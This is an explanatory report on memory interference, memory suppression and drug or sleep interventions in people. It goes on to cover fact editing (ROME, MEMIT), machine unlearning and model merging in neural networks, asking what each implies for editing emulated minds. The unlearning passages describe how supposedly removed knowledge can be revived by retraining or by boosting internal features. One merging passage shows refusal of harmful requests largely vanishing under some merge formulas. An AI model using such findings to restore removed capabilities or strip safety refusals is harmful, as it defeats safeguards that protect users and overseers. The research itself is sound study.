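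Learning more facts about something can slow people's recognition of each fact, even when they forget none of them. Anderson (1983), in *Retrieval of Information from Long-Term Memory*, describes experiments in which people memorised 26 sentences such as "A doctor is in the bank". They then saw sentences on a screen and pressed a button to say whether they had learned each one. They took about 1.11 seconds to recognise a sentence if its person and place appeared in no other sentence, and 1.36 seconds if each appeared in three. Psychologists call this the fan effect, because more links fan out from each concept. Anderson's explanation is that a cue has a limited amount of activation to pass on, which is divided among the facts attached to it.

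In another of these experiments, people learned invented facts about famous people, such as that Napoleon was a singer. The more invented facts they learned about someone, the longer they took to confirm true facts they had known for years, even though they knew the invented ones were fantasy. Adding memories to an emulation might slow its recall in the same way, whether or not the emulated person believed them.

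People can be quicker to recall facts about things they know well, even though the fan effect alone would make experts the slowest to answer questions about their own subject. People confirmed that Ted Kennedy was a senator in 2.16 seconds, but took 2.50 seconds for the less famous Birch Bayh. Practice is part of the reason. When people saw the same sentences 600 times over five weeks, their response times approached 0.36 seconds whether or not the sentences shared words, so the fan effect would eventually have disappeared.

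Facts also interfere less with each other if they fit together. People who had learned that Marty produced a sour note and that his seam was split were slower if they also learned that he had painted a barn. Learning that he had played damaged bagpipes, which explains the other two facts, did not slow them. But they may only have been checking whether a sentence fitted the story, because the slowing returned when Anderson and Lynne Reder ran a similar test in which the false sentences fitted the story too.

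In *The Connection Between Associative Memory and Semantic Similarity*, Link, Frassinelli and colleagues (2026) replicated the effect in Dutch. In a second experiment, people were again slower and less accurate when the sentences shared no words but some of their words had similar meanings. Two memories can therefore interfere because their contents are alike, as in the Hopfield network.

### When similar events blur

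The memory models also predict that many similar memories will fuse into a prototype. The psychologist Marigold Linton found something close to this when she recorded events from her own life every day for six years and regularly tested herself on them. She often travelled to meetings of the same committee, and eventually she could no longer tell most of the trips apart, although she knew well what such a trip was like.

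Blurring can also produce errors. The review *Cognitive and neural mechanisms underlying false memories* explains that people can mix in details from similar events when they reconstruct a memory. The result may feel like a vivid memory of a single occasion. This happens to healthy people with ordinary memories, and it is the human counterpart of a blended state in an overloaded network.

### Does repeating one memory harm others?

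Duplicating a memory in the Hopfield network makes every other memory harder to recall, but in people the harm seems to depend on whether the memories share a cue and on how the person has to retrieve them.

Memories that share a cue clearly interfere with each other. Anderson found that when people had studied one fact about a person four times, they took longer to recognise it if they had studied the other fact about that person eight times rather than twice. On his account, the first fact receives a third of the activation in the first case (4 out of 12) and two-thirds in the second (4 out of 6). Another psychologist, Michael Anderson, showed in 1994 with Robert and Elizabeth Bjork that recalling one memory can make people forget others linked to the same cue. People learned pairs such as "fruit–orange" and "fruit–banana". Practising "orange" reduced their later recall of words like "banana"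 to about 38%, compared with 49% for words from categories they had not practised.

Repetition also makes it harder to learn something new about the same thing. *Relationship Between Item and Source Memory* describes an experiment in which people saw some drawings more often than others and then had to learn a new source for each one. The more often they had seen a drawing, the harder this was.

Memories without a shared cue seem better protected. To test them, researchers give people lists of words in which they strengthen all of the words, none of them or half. In 1990 Roger Ratcliff, Steven Clark and Richard Shiffrin found that when people only had to say whether a word had been on the mixed list, the strong words did little or no harm to their memory of the weak ones. When people had to write down all the words they could remember, they did remember the weak words less well if the list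 also contained strong ones. *Spaced repetition and list-strength in recognition memory* (2026) notes that many people find it intuitive that weak words would suffer most in the mixed list, where they compete with strong ones.

Shiffrin's group suggested that repetition makes the record of a word more detailed, and therefore easier to tell apart from other words. In the Hopfield network, storing a pattern ten times makes it stronger but no more distinctive. Repetition therefore probably harms unrelated memories less in people than in the network. None of these experiments measured whether the harm grows with the square of the number of repetitions, as it does in the network.

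If an operator duplicated an emulated person's memory of a funeral, the person might still recognise a photograph of a family picnic. But when they thought about their family without a prompt, the funeral would tend to come to mind first.

### People who remember almost every day

A few people remember far more of their lives than usual. The systematic review *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* describes people who, given a date from decades ago, can often say which day of the week it was and what they did. The ability covers only their own lives and public events they remember personally. The first such person researchers studied in detail, in 2006, was a woman known as AJ.

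People with highly superior autobiographical memory (HSAM) seem to learn normally and forget less. LePort, Stark and colleagues (2016), in *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory*, asked an HSAM group and a control group about events from one week, one month, one year and ten years earlier. Both groups recalled the same number of events from the past week, but the HSAM group recalled more at the longer delays. A month later, the researchers unexpectedly asked about the same week again, and the HSAM group's accounts were very consistent with their first ones.

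People with highly superior autobiographical memory (HSAM) still form false memories. In 2013 Lawrence Patihis and colleagues gave 20 people with HSAM and 38 controls several standard tests of false memory. One tested whether they would remember seeing an obvious word that had been left out of a list of related words, such as "sleep" from a list about beds and dreams. Another gave them misleading details about a series of photographs they had seen. The HSAM group was about as susceptible as the controls. An emulation with an excellent memory could therefore still be confident in a false memory.

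AJ called her remembering "non-stop, uncontrollable and totally exhausting". Others have been happier with it, such as the American actress Marilu Henner, who has written a book encouraging people to improve their memories. AJ's distress may have come less from how much she remembered than from being unable to stop. LePort and colleagues found that the consistency of people's recall was related to their obsessive–compulsive tendencies. Perhaps people strengthen their memories by repeatedly going over them, or perhaps people go over their memories more because they are vivid. The study doesn't show which explanation is right. For an emulation, the first would call for help in controlling recall, and the second for a less retentive memory.

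### Deliberately not remembering

In 2001 Michael Anderson and Collin Green introduced the think/no-think procedure for studying that kind of control. As the review *Controlling unwanted memories* explains, people first learn pairs of unrelated words. They then see the first word of a pair and must either recall its partner or keep the partner out of mind, without looking away. Later they try to recall all the partners, including those from baseline pairs, whose first words they did not see in the middle stage.

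Suppressing a memory has a modest effect on later recall. In *What Do We Really Know about Cognitive Inhibition*, people recalled 83% of the baseline words and 75% of those they had suppressed. The difference is typically 6 to 9 percentage points. A similar loss appeared when the final test used a different cue, which suggests that people had not just learned to ignore the original one. Suppression also weakens memories of pictures. In *Direct Suppression as a Mechanism for Controlling Unpleasant Memories in Daily Life*, people could still identify 93% of the unpleasant scenes they had suppressed, compared with 99% of the others, but they recalled an average of 9.8 details instead of 11.1.

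Other laboratories have disputed the effect. The 2025 review *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* lists at least seven papers that failed to find it in healthy people. It also describes two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, that both found a small-to-moderate effect. The effect is therefore probably real but easy to miss in a single experiment. However, one of the meta-analyses found no significant effect in people with mental health problems or milder symptoms, who would have the most reason to want it.

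*Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts* (Mamat and Anderson, 2023) tested whether this training could help 120 adults in 16 countries. The participants listed events they feared might happen, along with neutral and hopeful ones, and gave each event a cue word. Over three days, 61 people practised suppressing their fears and 59 practised suppressing neutral events. They did this 36 times for each event, looking at the cue word for four seconds without imagining the event.

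After training in suppression, only one of 120 participants recalled more details of the suppressed events than before, which is evidence against the old worry, going back to Freud, that suppressed thoughts return more strongly. The events had become less vivid and less upsetting, and people who had suppressed fears improved more on an overall measure of mental health than people who had suppressed neutral events (p = 0.045). Among 23 people with high anxiety who had suppressed fears, worry fell by 44%.

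Extreme scores tend to move back towards the average on retesting, which could explain why the most anxious people improved. Mamat and Anderson reply that this should have happened equally in the neutral group, where anxiety predicted improvement much less well. Their reply is reasonable, but some subgroups were very small. For example, only 11 of the people who suppressed fears had probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

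Three months later, people could recall the suppressed events as well as those they had not suppressed. The fear group was still less depressed than before training, but its overall mental health no longer differed from the neutral group's. Anxious people kept more of the benefit. The forgetting had worn off by then, so it cannot explain the remaining benefit. More plausibly, people had learned a skill, which 82% kept using against the same fears without being told to. An operator who weakened the same thoughts in an emulation would not give the person that skill.

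The training also concerned imagined future events, so the results don't show whether it would work as well for memories of an assault or a death.

### Propranolol at recall

Most attempts to interrupt reconsolidation in people have used propranolol, which blocks some of the effects of the stress-related messenger noradrenaline.

In 2009 Merel Kindt and colleagues in Amsterdam taught volunteers to expect a shock when they saw a certain picture. The next day the volunteers took propranolol or a placebo and saw the picture again. A day later, the picture no longer made those who had taken the drug startle more strongly at a loud noise, but they still expected the shock. The drug had apparently removed the fear response and left the factual memory in place.

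Researchers, including Kindt's own group, have had difficulty repeating this result. Bos, Beckers and Kindt (2014) report failing to repeat it with 44 people in *Noradrenergic Blockade of Memory Reconsolidation*. *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation* (2017) reports another failure from the same laboratory, and Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022) describe a third in *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*. Elsewhere, Chalkia, Weermeijer and colleagues (2019) reported *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression*.

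*Modification of Fear Memory by Pharmacological and Behavioural Interventions during Reconsolidation* (2016) shows how a failed attempt to weaken a fear memory can look like a success. People who had taken propranolol showed less fear of the picture they had been reminded of than of another picture linked to shocks. Comparison with the placebo group showed that this was because fear of the second picture had risen, not because fear of the first had fallen.

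Results with real fears are mixed as well. In *Re-encountering the phobic cue within days after a reconsolidation intervention is crucial*, Peters, Filmer and colleagues (2025) had 69 people with spider phobia stand in front of an open terrarium while a researcher sprayed the tarantula inside with water to make it move. Within five minutes, the participants took propranolol or a placebo. Both groups improved about equally at first. Over the following year, the drug did better than the placebo, but only among people who had encountered spiders again two days after treatment rather than four weeks after. Peters and colleagues suggest that people need to experience the change in their own behaviour soon after treatment for it to last. If they are right, an emulation whose fear memory had been edited might also need to face what it used to fear soon after the edit.

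*Reduction of PTSD Symptoms With Pre-Reactivation Propranolol Therapy* (Brunet, 2018) reports the most encouraging trial in PTSD. Sixty adults recalled their trauma once a week for six weeks, each time 90 minutes after taking propranolol or a placebo. Both groups improved, but the propranolol group improved more. Six months later, the propranolol group averaged 52.0 on a clinician-rated symptom scale and the placebo group 69.2, according to Psychiatric News' *Propranolol May Help PTSD Patients* (2018).

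A French trial by Pascal Roullet and colleagues used a similar procedure with 66 patients. It found no significant difference between the propranolol and placebo groups a week after treatment, according to the review *Pharmacological memory modulation to augment trauma-focused psychotherapy for PTSD* (2023). Three months after treatment, the propranolol group had continued to improve while the placebo group had got worse.

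*Systematic review and meta-analysis of propranolol in the prevention and treatment* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined seven trials with 251 people and estimated a relative risk of 0.65 in favour of the drug. This estimate is of little use for judging reconsolidation, because four of the trials gave propranolol within hours of the trauma to prevent PTSD from developing, and another compared it with an antidepressant. Brunet's trial also had no group that took the drug without recalling the trauma, so propranolol may only have made the memory easier to face, and repeatedly facing a memory is itself a treatment. The question remains open, and CTIS's *Women victims of violences*, a register entry from June 2026, describes a new French trial of the same method.

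Even without a drug, fear can fall after recall for more than one reason. *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales* (2025) tested Monfils's method, a single reminder followed by many harmless repetitions, in people. Fear fell soon afterwards, but not when magnetic pulses disrupted a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in self-control. A later loss of fear, specific to the cue in the reminder, seemed to have a different cause. Someone who checked an edited emulation only on the first day could mistake temporary control of fear for a lasting change.

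### Electric shocks and sounds during sleep

Electroconvulsive therapy (ECT) is a treatment for severe depression in which doctors pass a current through an anaesthetised patient's brain to cause a seizure. Marijn Kroes and colleagues used it to test reconsolidation in about 40 patients who were already receiving it. The patients watched two disturbing slide shows, one about a boy hit by a car and one about an attack on a woman, according to Science News' *Bad memories fade with a short jolt*. A week later the researchers reminded them of one story.

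Patients who then had ECT scored close to chance on multiple-choice questions about that story a day later but remembered the other story much better, according to BioEd Online's *Zapping brain can help spot clean nasty memories*. A second group took the test soon after ECT and recalled both stories equally well, Medical Xpress (2013) reports. The loss therefore took time to develop, as expected if ECT had stopped the memory from stabilizing again. A third group had the reminder without ECT and showed no such loss.

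This is the most striking case of people losing the facts of a recalled memory, but the memory was of a slide show seen a week earlier. A trial published in 2020, *Effectiveness of Emotional Memory Reactivation vs Control Memory Reactivation Before Electroconvulsive Therapy*, had depressed patients recall their own emotional memories before each ECT session. They did no better than patients who recalled something else, and relapsed just as often. One explanation the researchers offer is that these memories were too old and strong to become unstable.

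A gentler method strengthens a competing memory during sleep. In a 2024 experiment, Tao Xia and colleagues taught people to associate nonsense words with unpleasant pictures. The next evening they also paired half of the words with pleasant pictures, and that night they quietly played recordings of the words as people slept. For words that had been paired with both kinds of picture and played overnight, people recalled fewer of the unpleasant pictures in the morning, and the pleasant ones came to mind more often. PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate a novel sleep based technique to weaken negative memories* cautions that nobody knows whether the effect lasts for months, and that a severe trauma may have no suitable positive memory to compete with it.

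*Targeted memory reactivation during sleep improves emotional memory modulation following imagery rescripting* (2024) tested 80 healthy people on memories of unpleasant events from their own lives. Each person first reimagined an event going better, which by itself helped considerably. Some then slept at home wearing a headband that played words from the new version, and their memories became less vivid and distressing than those of people who heard neutral words or none.

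Cues given during sleep can also harm memory, as Joensen, Harrington and colleagues (2022) showed in *Targeted memory reactivation during sleep can induce forgetting of overlapping memories*. The cues don't strengthen every kind of memory control, either. *Sleep reactivation did not boost suppression-induced forgetting* reports that they did not increase the forgetting produced by think/no-think training.

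### Easing a memory without removing it

For welfare, the most useful possibility these experiments raise is that a memory might stop hurting while the person still knows what happened. The mouse study *Effects of Propranolol, a β-noradrenergic Antagonist, on Memory Consolidation and Reconsolidation* says that most patients don't want to erase their memories and would rather stop being bothered by them. Someone editing an emulation could try to weaken the connections between a memory and the fear response without changing the memory of the event itself.

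However, there is little evidence that feelings and facts separate this cleanly. Most of it comes from volunteers who had learned to fear a picture, and the effect often fails to appear. The PTSD trials measured symptoms, so a lower score doesn't show that every detail of the memory survived. Fear can also be useful. A woman who remembered a violent partner's attacks but no longer felt afraid of him might be slower to get away.

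The people in these trials had also agreed to take part, and many took an active part in their treatment. Peters's team explained the treatment beforehand and let participants stop, which six did because the tarantula distressed them too much. Placebo groups also improved, perhaps partly because they expected to. An emulated person whose operator secretly weakened a memory would have no such expectation, no chance to stop and no success of their own to build on. They might notice only that they had stopped grieving for someone, without knowing why.

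## Editing, unlearning and merging in artificial neural networks

Anyone who downloads an open large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, can read and rewrite all of its connections. No other systems combine this access with so much stored knowledge. Researchers use this access to change single facts, remove whole topics and combine separately trained models. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, the philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that alters the beliefs of an emulation called Emma, and they cite research on editing language models as an example of methods for doing this.

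The analogy is loose. A language model learns by predicting the next word in vast amounts of text. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how much every connection strength, or weight, contributed to each error and adjusts them all, whereas living synapses probably respond mainly to activity nearby. The model has also never lived through anything, so changing its answer about a landmark is more like changing a person's general knowledge than their memory of a holiday. Signals pass through a fixed stack of layers instead of settling into an attractor, and the weights normally stay frozen while people use the model, whereas an emulation would go on learning. Exact numbers from these networks are therefore unlikely to hold for an emulation, but the ways edits fail are still informative.

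### Catastrophic forgetting

In catastrophic forgetting, new learning quickly overwrites what a network already knew. Zenke and Laborieux illustrate this with handwritten digits. A network first learns to tell zeros from ones and gets almost all of them right. When it then trains only on twos and threes, its accuracy on those rises to nearly 100%, while its accuracy on zeros and ones falls close to chance.

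The network forgets because backpropagation changes whichever weights reduce the current error, including weights that the earlier task depends on. Unlike a Hopfield network in a blackout, it has enough capacity, since the same network can learn all ten digits if the examples are mixed together. Any loss of performance on the old examples then shows up as an error, and later updates repair it. Engineers can therefore protect old knowledge by continuing to train on some of the old examples, or by making the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks harder to change.

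A faithful emulation would learn by the brain's rules, so it should forget no faster than a person does. But it might forget faster if an editor used backpropagation to teach it something. An emulated person taught Portuguese overnight this way might wake up with worse Spanish, and the editor could not rehearse the person's old memories to prevent this without knowing what they were.

### Changing one fact

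A more precise method changes one fact by calculation. The classic example is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Meng, Bau and colleagues developed it for GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022).

They first looked for where the model retrieves a fact. They gave it the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". Then they ran it again with noise added to the name "Space Needle", which made the right answer less likely. In a third run they kept the noise but restored the internal activity at a single location to its value from the first run. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one location in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those percentage points. Most of this effect came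 from the layer's feed-forward block, which processes each word separately, and little came from the attention block, which moves information between words.

Meng and colleagues then treated one matrix of weights in such a block, W, as a look-up table. A pattern of activity that stands for the subject, called the key, goes in. A pattern that carries what the model has learned about the subject, called the value, comes out. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

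1. It finds the key, k\*, by running the model on the name "Space Needle" after 50 random openings and averaging the patterns that enter W.
2. It searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the normal output. The search penalises changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower.
3. It writes the pair into the weights.

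The last step uses the formula

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the output the editor wants and the one the model now gives. C, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia, measures how heavily other text uses each input to the matrix. Multiplying by the inverse of C shifts the change towards inputs that other facts rarely use. The update has rank one because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

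Suppose, for example, that there are two inputs and one output, the Space Needle's key is (1, 1), and its output has to rise by 1. If C is 9 for the first input and 1 for the second, the formula adds 0.1 to the first weight and 0.9 to the second. The Space Needle's output rises by 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, while the output for a fact that uses only the first input shifts by 0.1. Adding 0.5 to both weights would also have raised the Space Needle's output by 1, but it would have shifted the other fact's output five times as far.

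On a test of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. But the edit works in only one direction, changing the model's answers about the Space Needle but not its answers about the landmarks of Seattle.

ROME adds a change to the weights that outweighs the earlier changes that stored "Seattle", so there is no need to identify those earlier changes. Someone editing an emulation could try the same thing, and wouldn't have to separate a holiday's contribution to a synapse from that of a parent's voice. They would still need a substitute for C, perhaps recordings of a copy's neurons as it remembered many different things. The edit would also only overwrite the old memory, which might remain elsewhere in the network.

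### Effects on other facts

Editing one fact in a model can unintentionally change others. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, a 2026 paper, distinguishes two kinds of these ripple effects. Changing a person's birthplace may alter other answers about the same person, which a tester would think to check. It may also alter facts that seem unrelated but that the model represents with similar activity, and a tester would have little idea which facts to check.

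The opposite failure is that facts that should change with an edit do not. If the Space Needle were in Paris, it would also be in France, and visitors would pay for the lift in euros. *SUIT* (2025) measured this failure with 100 single edits about well-known subjects, using three methods: MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can insert thousands of facts at once; AlphaEdit, which confines each change to directions that existing knowledge does not use; and SUIT itself.

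| | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that follow logically from the edit come out right | 19% | 21% | 26% |
| Facts that should stay the same do so | 7% | 100% | 100% |

On one type of question that required combining the edited fact with another, all three methods scored zero.

AlphaEdit and SUIT protected other knowledge well but left the new fact isolated from related knowledge. If an editor made an emulated woman believe that her brother had moved to Lisbon, she might still set out to meet him in Leeds on Sunday. Unlike a language model with frozen weights, she could notice the contradiction and learn from it, but she might also conclude that something was wrong with her mind.

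### When edits accumulate

With older methods, a fairly small number of edits can ruin a model. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) describes using MEMIT to insert 100 medical facts, one after another, into Llama models. The models' scores on a general-knowledge quiz and a test of school mathematics fell to zero, and some of their output was random punctuation. AlphaEdit preserved most of the models' abilities after the same number of edits.

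Edits about a single subject are harder still. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), a method designed for this case scored 67.3% on a Llama model after 20 edits in a row and 59.2% after 40. This is worrying for emulations because a person's most important memories involve the same few people. Removing one marriage from someone's memory could easily take more than 40 changes.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, made 10,000 edits to a Llama model with 8 billion weights. When they made the edits one at a time, the editing methods MEMIT and AlphaEdit had both failed by the 2,000th edit. The model still worked after they made all 10,000 in a single calculation. As in catastrophic forgetting, the network had room for the new material, and the damage came from adding it piece by piece.

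The proposed explanation is that the weights drift. MEMIT calculates each edit without regard to earlier ones, and in the worst case the total change to the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits. For methods that take earlier edits into account, the worst-case change grows with the logarithm of that number. Going from 100 edits to 10,000 multiplies MEMIT's worst-case change by 100 but does not quite double that of the other methods.

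Liu and colleagues removed the growth altogether with a method that keeps the original weights and a running total of the keys from all earlier edits. After each new edit, it arrives at the weights that a single joint calculation would have given. (The match is exact only if edits to one layer don't affect the calculations for another.) They tested it on Qwen3-8B with a set of invented facts:

| | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
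|---|---|---|
| Gives the new answer | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| Gives it when the question is reworded | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Keeps its original answer to unrelated questions | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| Score on a broad exam of general knowledge | 72.5% | 70.5% |

The exam score suggests almost no harm to the model, but the row above it suggests that very few of its original answers survived. On another set of facts, a higher share of unrelated answers survived, 37–38%. These figures start at 1,000 edits, so they don't show how much of the loss the editing caused, but they show that a general test is a poor check on individual memories. An emulated person could likewise do well on an intelligence test after an edit altered much of what they remembered.

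Other methods postpone the collapse in different ways:

- Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, found that a model's general abilities depend heavily on a few dominant directions in its weight matrices, which repeated edits disrupt. Protecting those directions kept models working much better through as many as 20,000 edits.
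- *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) examines editors that also reach 20,000 edits and attributes their stability to a step that normalises the updates. Without this step, performance collapsed immediately.
- *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) combines rehearsal of earlier edits with changes at right angles to previous ones, and tests the combination on up to 5,000 edits.
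- *MEMOIR* (2025) stores up to 15,000 edits in a separate memory module, which it switches on only for questions that concern an edited fact.

For an emulated person, a separate module has the advantage that an operator could later remove it and leave the original synapses unchanged. Liu and colleagues' method suits an emulation less well because it assumes that only the editor changes the weights, whereas a person would keep learning between edits. Recalculating from the original weights would discard that learning unless the operator could add it back.

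### Removing knowledge

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular training data from a model, for example because the data is private or dangerous. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) explains that the exact solution is to retrain the model from scratch without that data. This usually costs too much, so most methods adjust the existing model instead. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) defines these methods as successful if the adjusted model behaves like one that was never trained on the data.

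No such comparison would be possible for a memory from before the scan, because it would require a version of the person who had lived the same life except for one event. For a later memory, an operator could restore a snapshot from just before the event and replay recordings of everything the person sensed afterwards. Even that would be a poor standard, because the recordings would include the event's consequences, such as a month in hospital after a car crash.

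Researchers usually test unlearning by asking the model about the removed material, but several studies show that a model can retain knowledge it fails to recall. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned language models on some of the supposedly removed facts, then tested them on other removed facts that could not be guessed from the retraining. Accuracy on these returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The test resembles an old one from psychology, in which people who seem to have forgotten a list relearn it faster than people who never knew it.

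The extra training need not include any of the removed material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* describes how forgotten content can return after training on harmless text, and identifies similar sentence structure as a main reason. A model that never had the data should not produce this content after the same training, so its return is a sign that the adjusted model still held it. *CATA* (2026) shows that when image classifiers unlearn several classes of picture one after another, unlearning the later classes can unintentionally restore some of their ability to recognise the earlier ones.

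*Erase or Hide?* (2025) offers an explanation for such recoveries. During unlearning, some neurons learn to suppress the knowledge without removing it. Later training can disrupt these neurons, so that the model can use the knowledge again. Extinction seems to suppress a rat's fear in a similar way.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies the same problem in a network simple enough that each part can be measured separately. The network reports which attributes are present in an input, and the researchers train it to stop reporting one of them. In one version they keep its first stage fixed, so that only the output stage can learn to suppress the report. The paper also sets a sensible standard for recovery. The network must report the attribute for inputs that have it and not for others, so reporting it more often is not enough. Similarly, before anyone concludes that an emulated person has recovered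 a lost memory of a crash, that person should have to reject false details about the crash as well as agree that it happened.

*Suppression or Deletion* (2026), the largest comparison of unlearning methods, tested 12 of them on image classifiers. The researchers identified internal features specific to the class each network had unlearned, then boosted those features while the network ran, without retraining it. Under most of the methods, the network again recognised much of the removed class. The surviving features resemble the silent engrams in amnesic mice.

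Surprisingly, the same test also restored the class in networks that the researchers had retrained without it, starting from a general pretrained network. The paper concludes that retraining did not remove features inherited from pretraining. That is probably right, but it makes a restoration test harder to interpret, because a network that can detect fur, whiskers and pointed ears has most of what it needs to recognise a cat, even if it retains nothing from the pictures it was meant to forget. Similarly, a person with no memory of their own wedding could describe it convincingly from what they know of other people's. An editor checking that a memory had been erased would need to ask about details that general knowledge could not supply.

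Most machine unlearning therefore suppresses knowledge rather than erasing it. This difference would matter more in an emulation than in a language model, because a model's weights stay fixed unless someone retrains it, while an emulated person's synapses would change every day through ordinary experience. If suppressed memories in a brain are as easy to revive as suppressed knowledge in these networks, some would return without anyone trying to revive them. It is uncertain whether they are that easy to revive, because the brain's learning rules are different and forgetting might also wear the traces away.

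### Merging separately trained models

Engineers often make several copies of a trained network, train each on different material and combine the results. This is the closest existing test of merging two copies of a person who have lived apart.

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, explain the main methods. The simplest, task arithmetic, adds up what each copy has learned:

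W(merged) = W₀ + λ × [(W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₀) + …]

The symbols mean the same as in the Lisbon and Oslo example, except that λ scales the changes. Setting λ to 1 adds the changes in full, and setting it to 1 divided by the number of copies averages the copies' weights.

The changes from different copies often conflict. Suppose training raises a weight by 0.30 in one copy, lowers it by 0.20 in another and raises it by 0.01 in a third. Adding these changes raises the weight by 0.11, which is too little for the first copy and in the wrong direction for the second. Two methods, TIES and DARE, reduce conflict by discarding part of what the copies learned. TIES first drops the smallest changes, here the 0.01. It then compares the total size of the increases and decreases and combines only the changes in the stronger direction, so it keeps the 0.30 increase and discards the 0.20 decrease. DARE deletes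 a random share of each copy's changes and enlarges the rest to compensate.

#### How much merging loses

The losses range from trivial to disastrous. *Command A* (2025) describes a commercial language model with 111 billion weights. The company Cohere trained several specialist versions of the model to merge them. The merged model lost an average of only 1.8% of the specialists' performance, with the largest loss in programming.

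Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, got much worse results. They trained eight copies of a model, each on a different language task, then merged them, and repeated this with eight base models. When they merged the copies by averaging their weights, the merged model lost between 14% and 29% of the specialised copies' accuracy, depending on the base model. The loss varied widely between tasks. In the largest model, accuracy at judging whether a film review was positive fell only from 97.1% to 95.1%, but accuracy on a small test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 84.5% to 12.7%. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the merged model was systematically wrong. Someone who merged with their copy might similarly keep some memories intact and be confidently wrong about others.

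In this study, the results depended very heavily on the choice of tasks, with no significant difference between methods. The difference between two models' internal responses to the same input was a better guide to whether they would merge badly than conflicts between individual weight changes, which did not predict this. This is partly for a geometrical reason. If two copies respond to the same photograph with patterns of activity a distance Δ apart, any single merged response must be at least Δ/2 away from one of them. Before merging two emulations, an operator could therefore show both the same pictures and compare their neural activity. In one group of eight models, replacing the task that fitted worst reduced the largest loss from 71% to 18%.

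Two copies of a person would probably merge better than Cao's specialist models did. Even if one lived in Lisbon and the other in Oslo, both would go on walking, talking and recognising the same friends, so most of their responses should stay similar. But the merge would have to meet a higher standard, because a merged person would want to remember particular days, not only perform tasks as a merged model must.

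#### Time apart

Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, found that training models separately for longer can make merging them work less well. They trained separate image classifiers on eight tasks for different lengths of time. Between 256 and 2,048 training steps, the classifiers' accuracy rose from 88.4% to 90.0%. But when they were merged with task arithmetic, TIES or DARE, the longer-trained classifiers produced a model about three percentage points less accurate than the shorter-trained ones did.

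They traced the loss to unusual examples. Networks learn typical pictures early and spend the later steps memorising odd ones, which require weight changes that help with little else and conflict with the other models' changes. The hardest 30% of examples made up more than half of what the networks forgot when merged. The Hopfield network lost the breakfast with the burnt toast in much the same way. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to keep two sets of personal memories through a merge, since people often value a memory for what made the day unusual.

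Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, partly disagree. They trained small language models in five areas for up to five times as long as was best for each model alone. The longest training made simple averaging 14–23 percentage points worse, but TIES worked best with models trained well past their individual best, gaining 2.5–8.7 points. They suggest the conflicting results may come from differences in the models and the training set-up. If so, models trained apart for a long time may still merge well, but the choice of method matters more.

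Their experiment also bears on Sotala and Valpola's question of whether memories can move between minds without carrying values with them. One of the five models had learned to refuse harmful requests. With the largest base model, the averaged network refused at most 25.5% of such requests, while the TIES network refused up to 68.5%. Refusing requests is a crude stand-in for a person's values, but the result shows that a disposition learned by one copy can mostly survive or mostly disappear, depending on the merging formula.

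#### What survives, and whether it works together

*Will it Merge?* (2026) finds that the best predictor of whether trained knowledge survives merging is how much the original model already knew about the subject. So a copy of an emulated mind that spent a month improving its Norwegian might keep more of what it learned than one that started learning the language from scratch.

Merging also preserves separate abilities more easily than it combines them. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that many reported gains shrink or vanish when a test requires the merged model to combine abilities that no single parent had. Similarly, a merged person might remember both Lisbon and Oslo but find it hard to compare them. Combining abilities does sometimes succeed. *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs* (2025) reports that merging models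 trained on finance and mathematics substantially improved performance on financial calculations, although adding mathematics to models focused on language made them worse at language tasks.

Hitit and colleagues tested merging under less controlled conditions, using 12 publicly available fine-tuned versions of each of four language models. Different people had trained these versions for different and sometimes conflicting purposes. Of six merging methods, only task arithmetic reliably improved on the original model, usually by less than 1% on average. TIES, which is designed to handle conflicts between models, performed about as well as the original.

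Another option is to place the two sets of weights side by side in a larger network instead of combining them. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) describes a translation model made this way from one copy trained on French and another trained on Portuguese. The joined model needed a small amount of further training on all its languages to recover its proficiency. For two copies of a person, this would mean a larger brain than either had and a period of shared experience in which its halves learned to work together, much as Sotala and Valpola expect of a brain and an exocortex.

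## What neuroscientists, doctors and the public say in surveys

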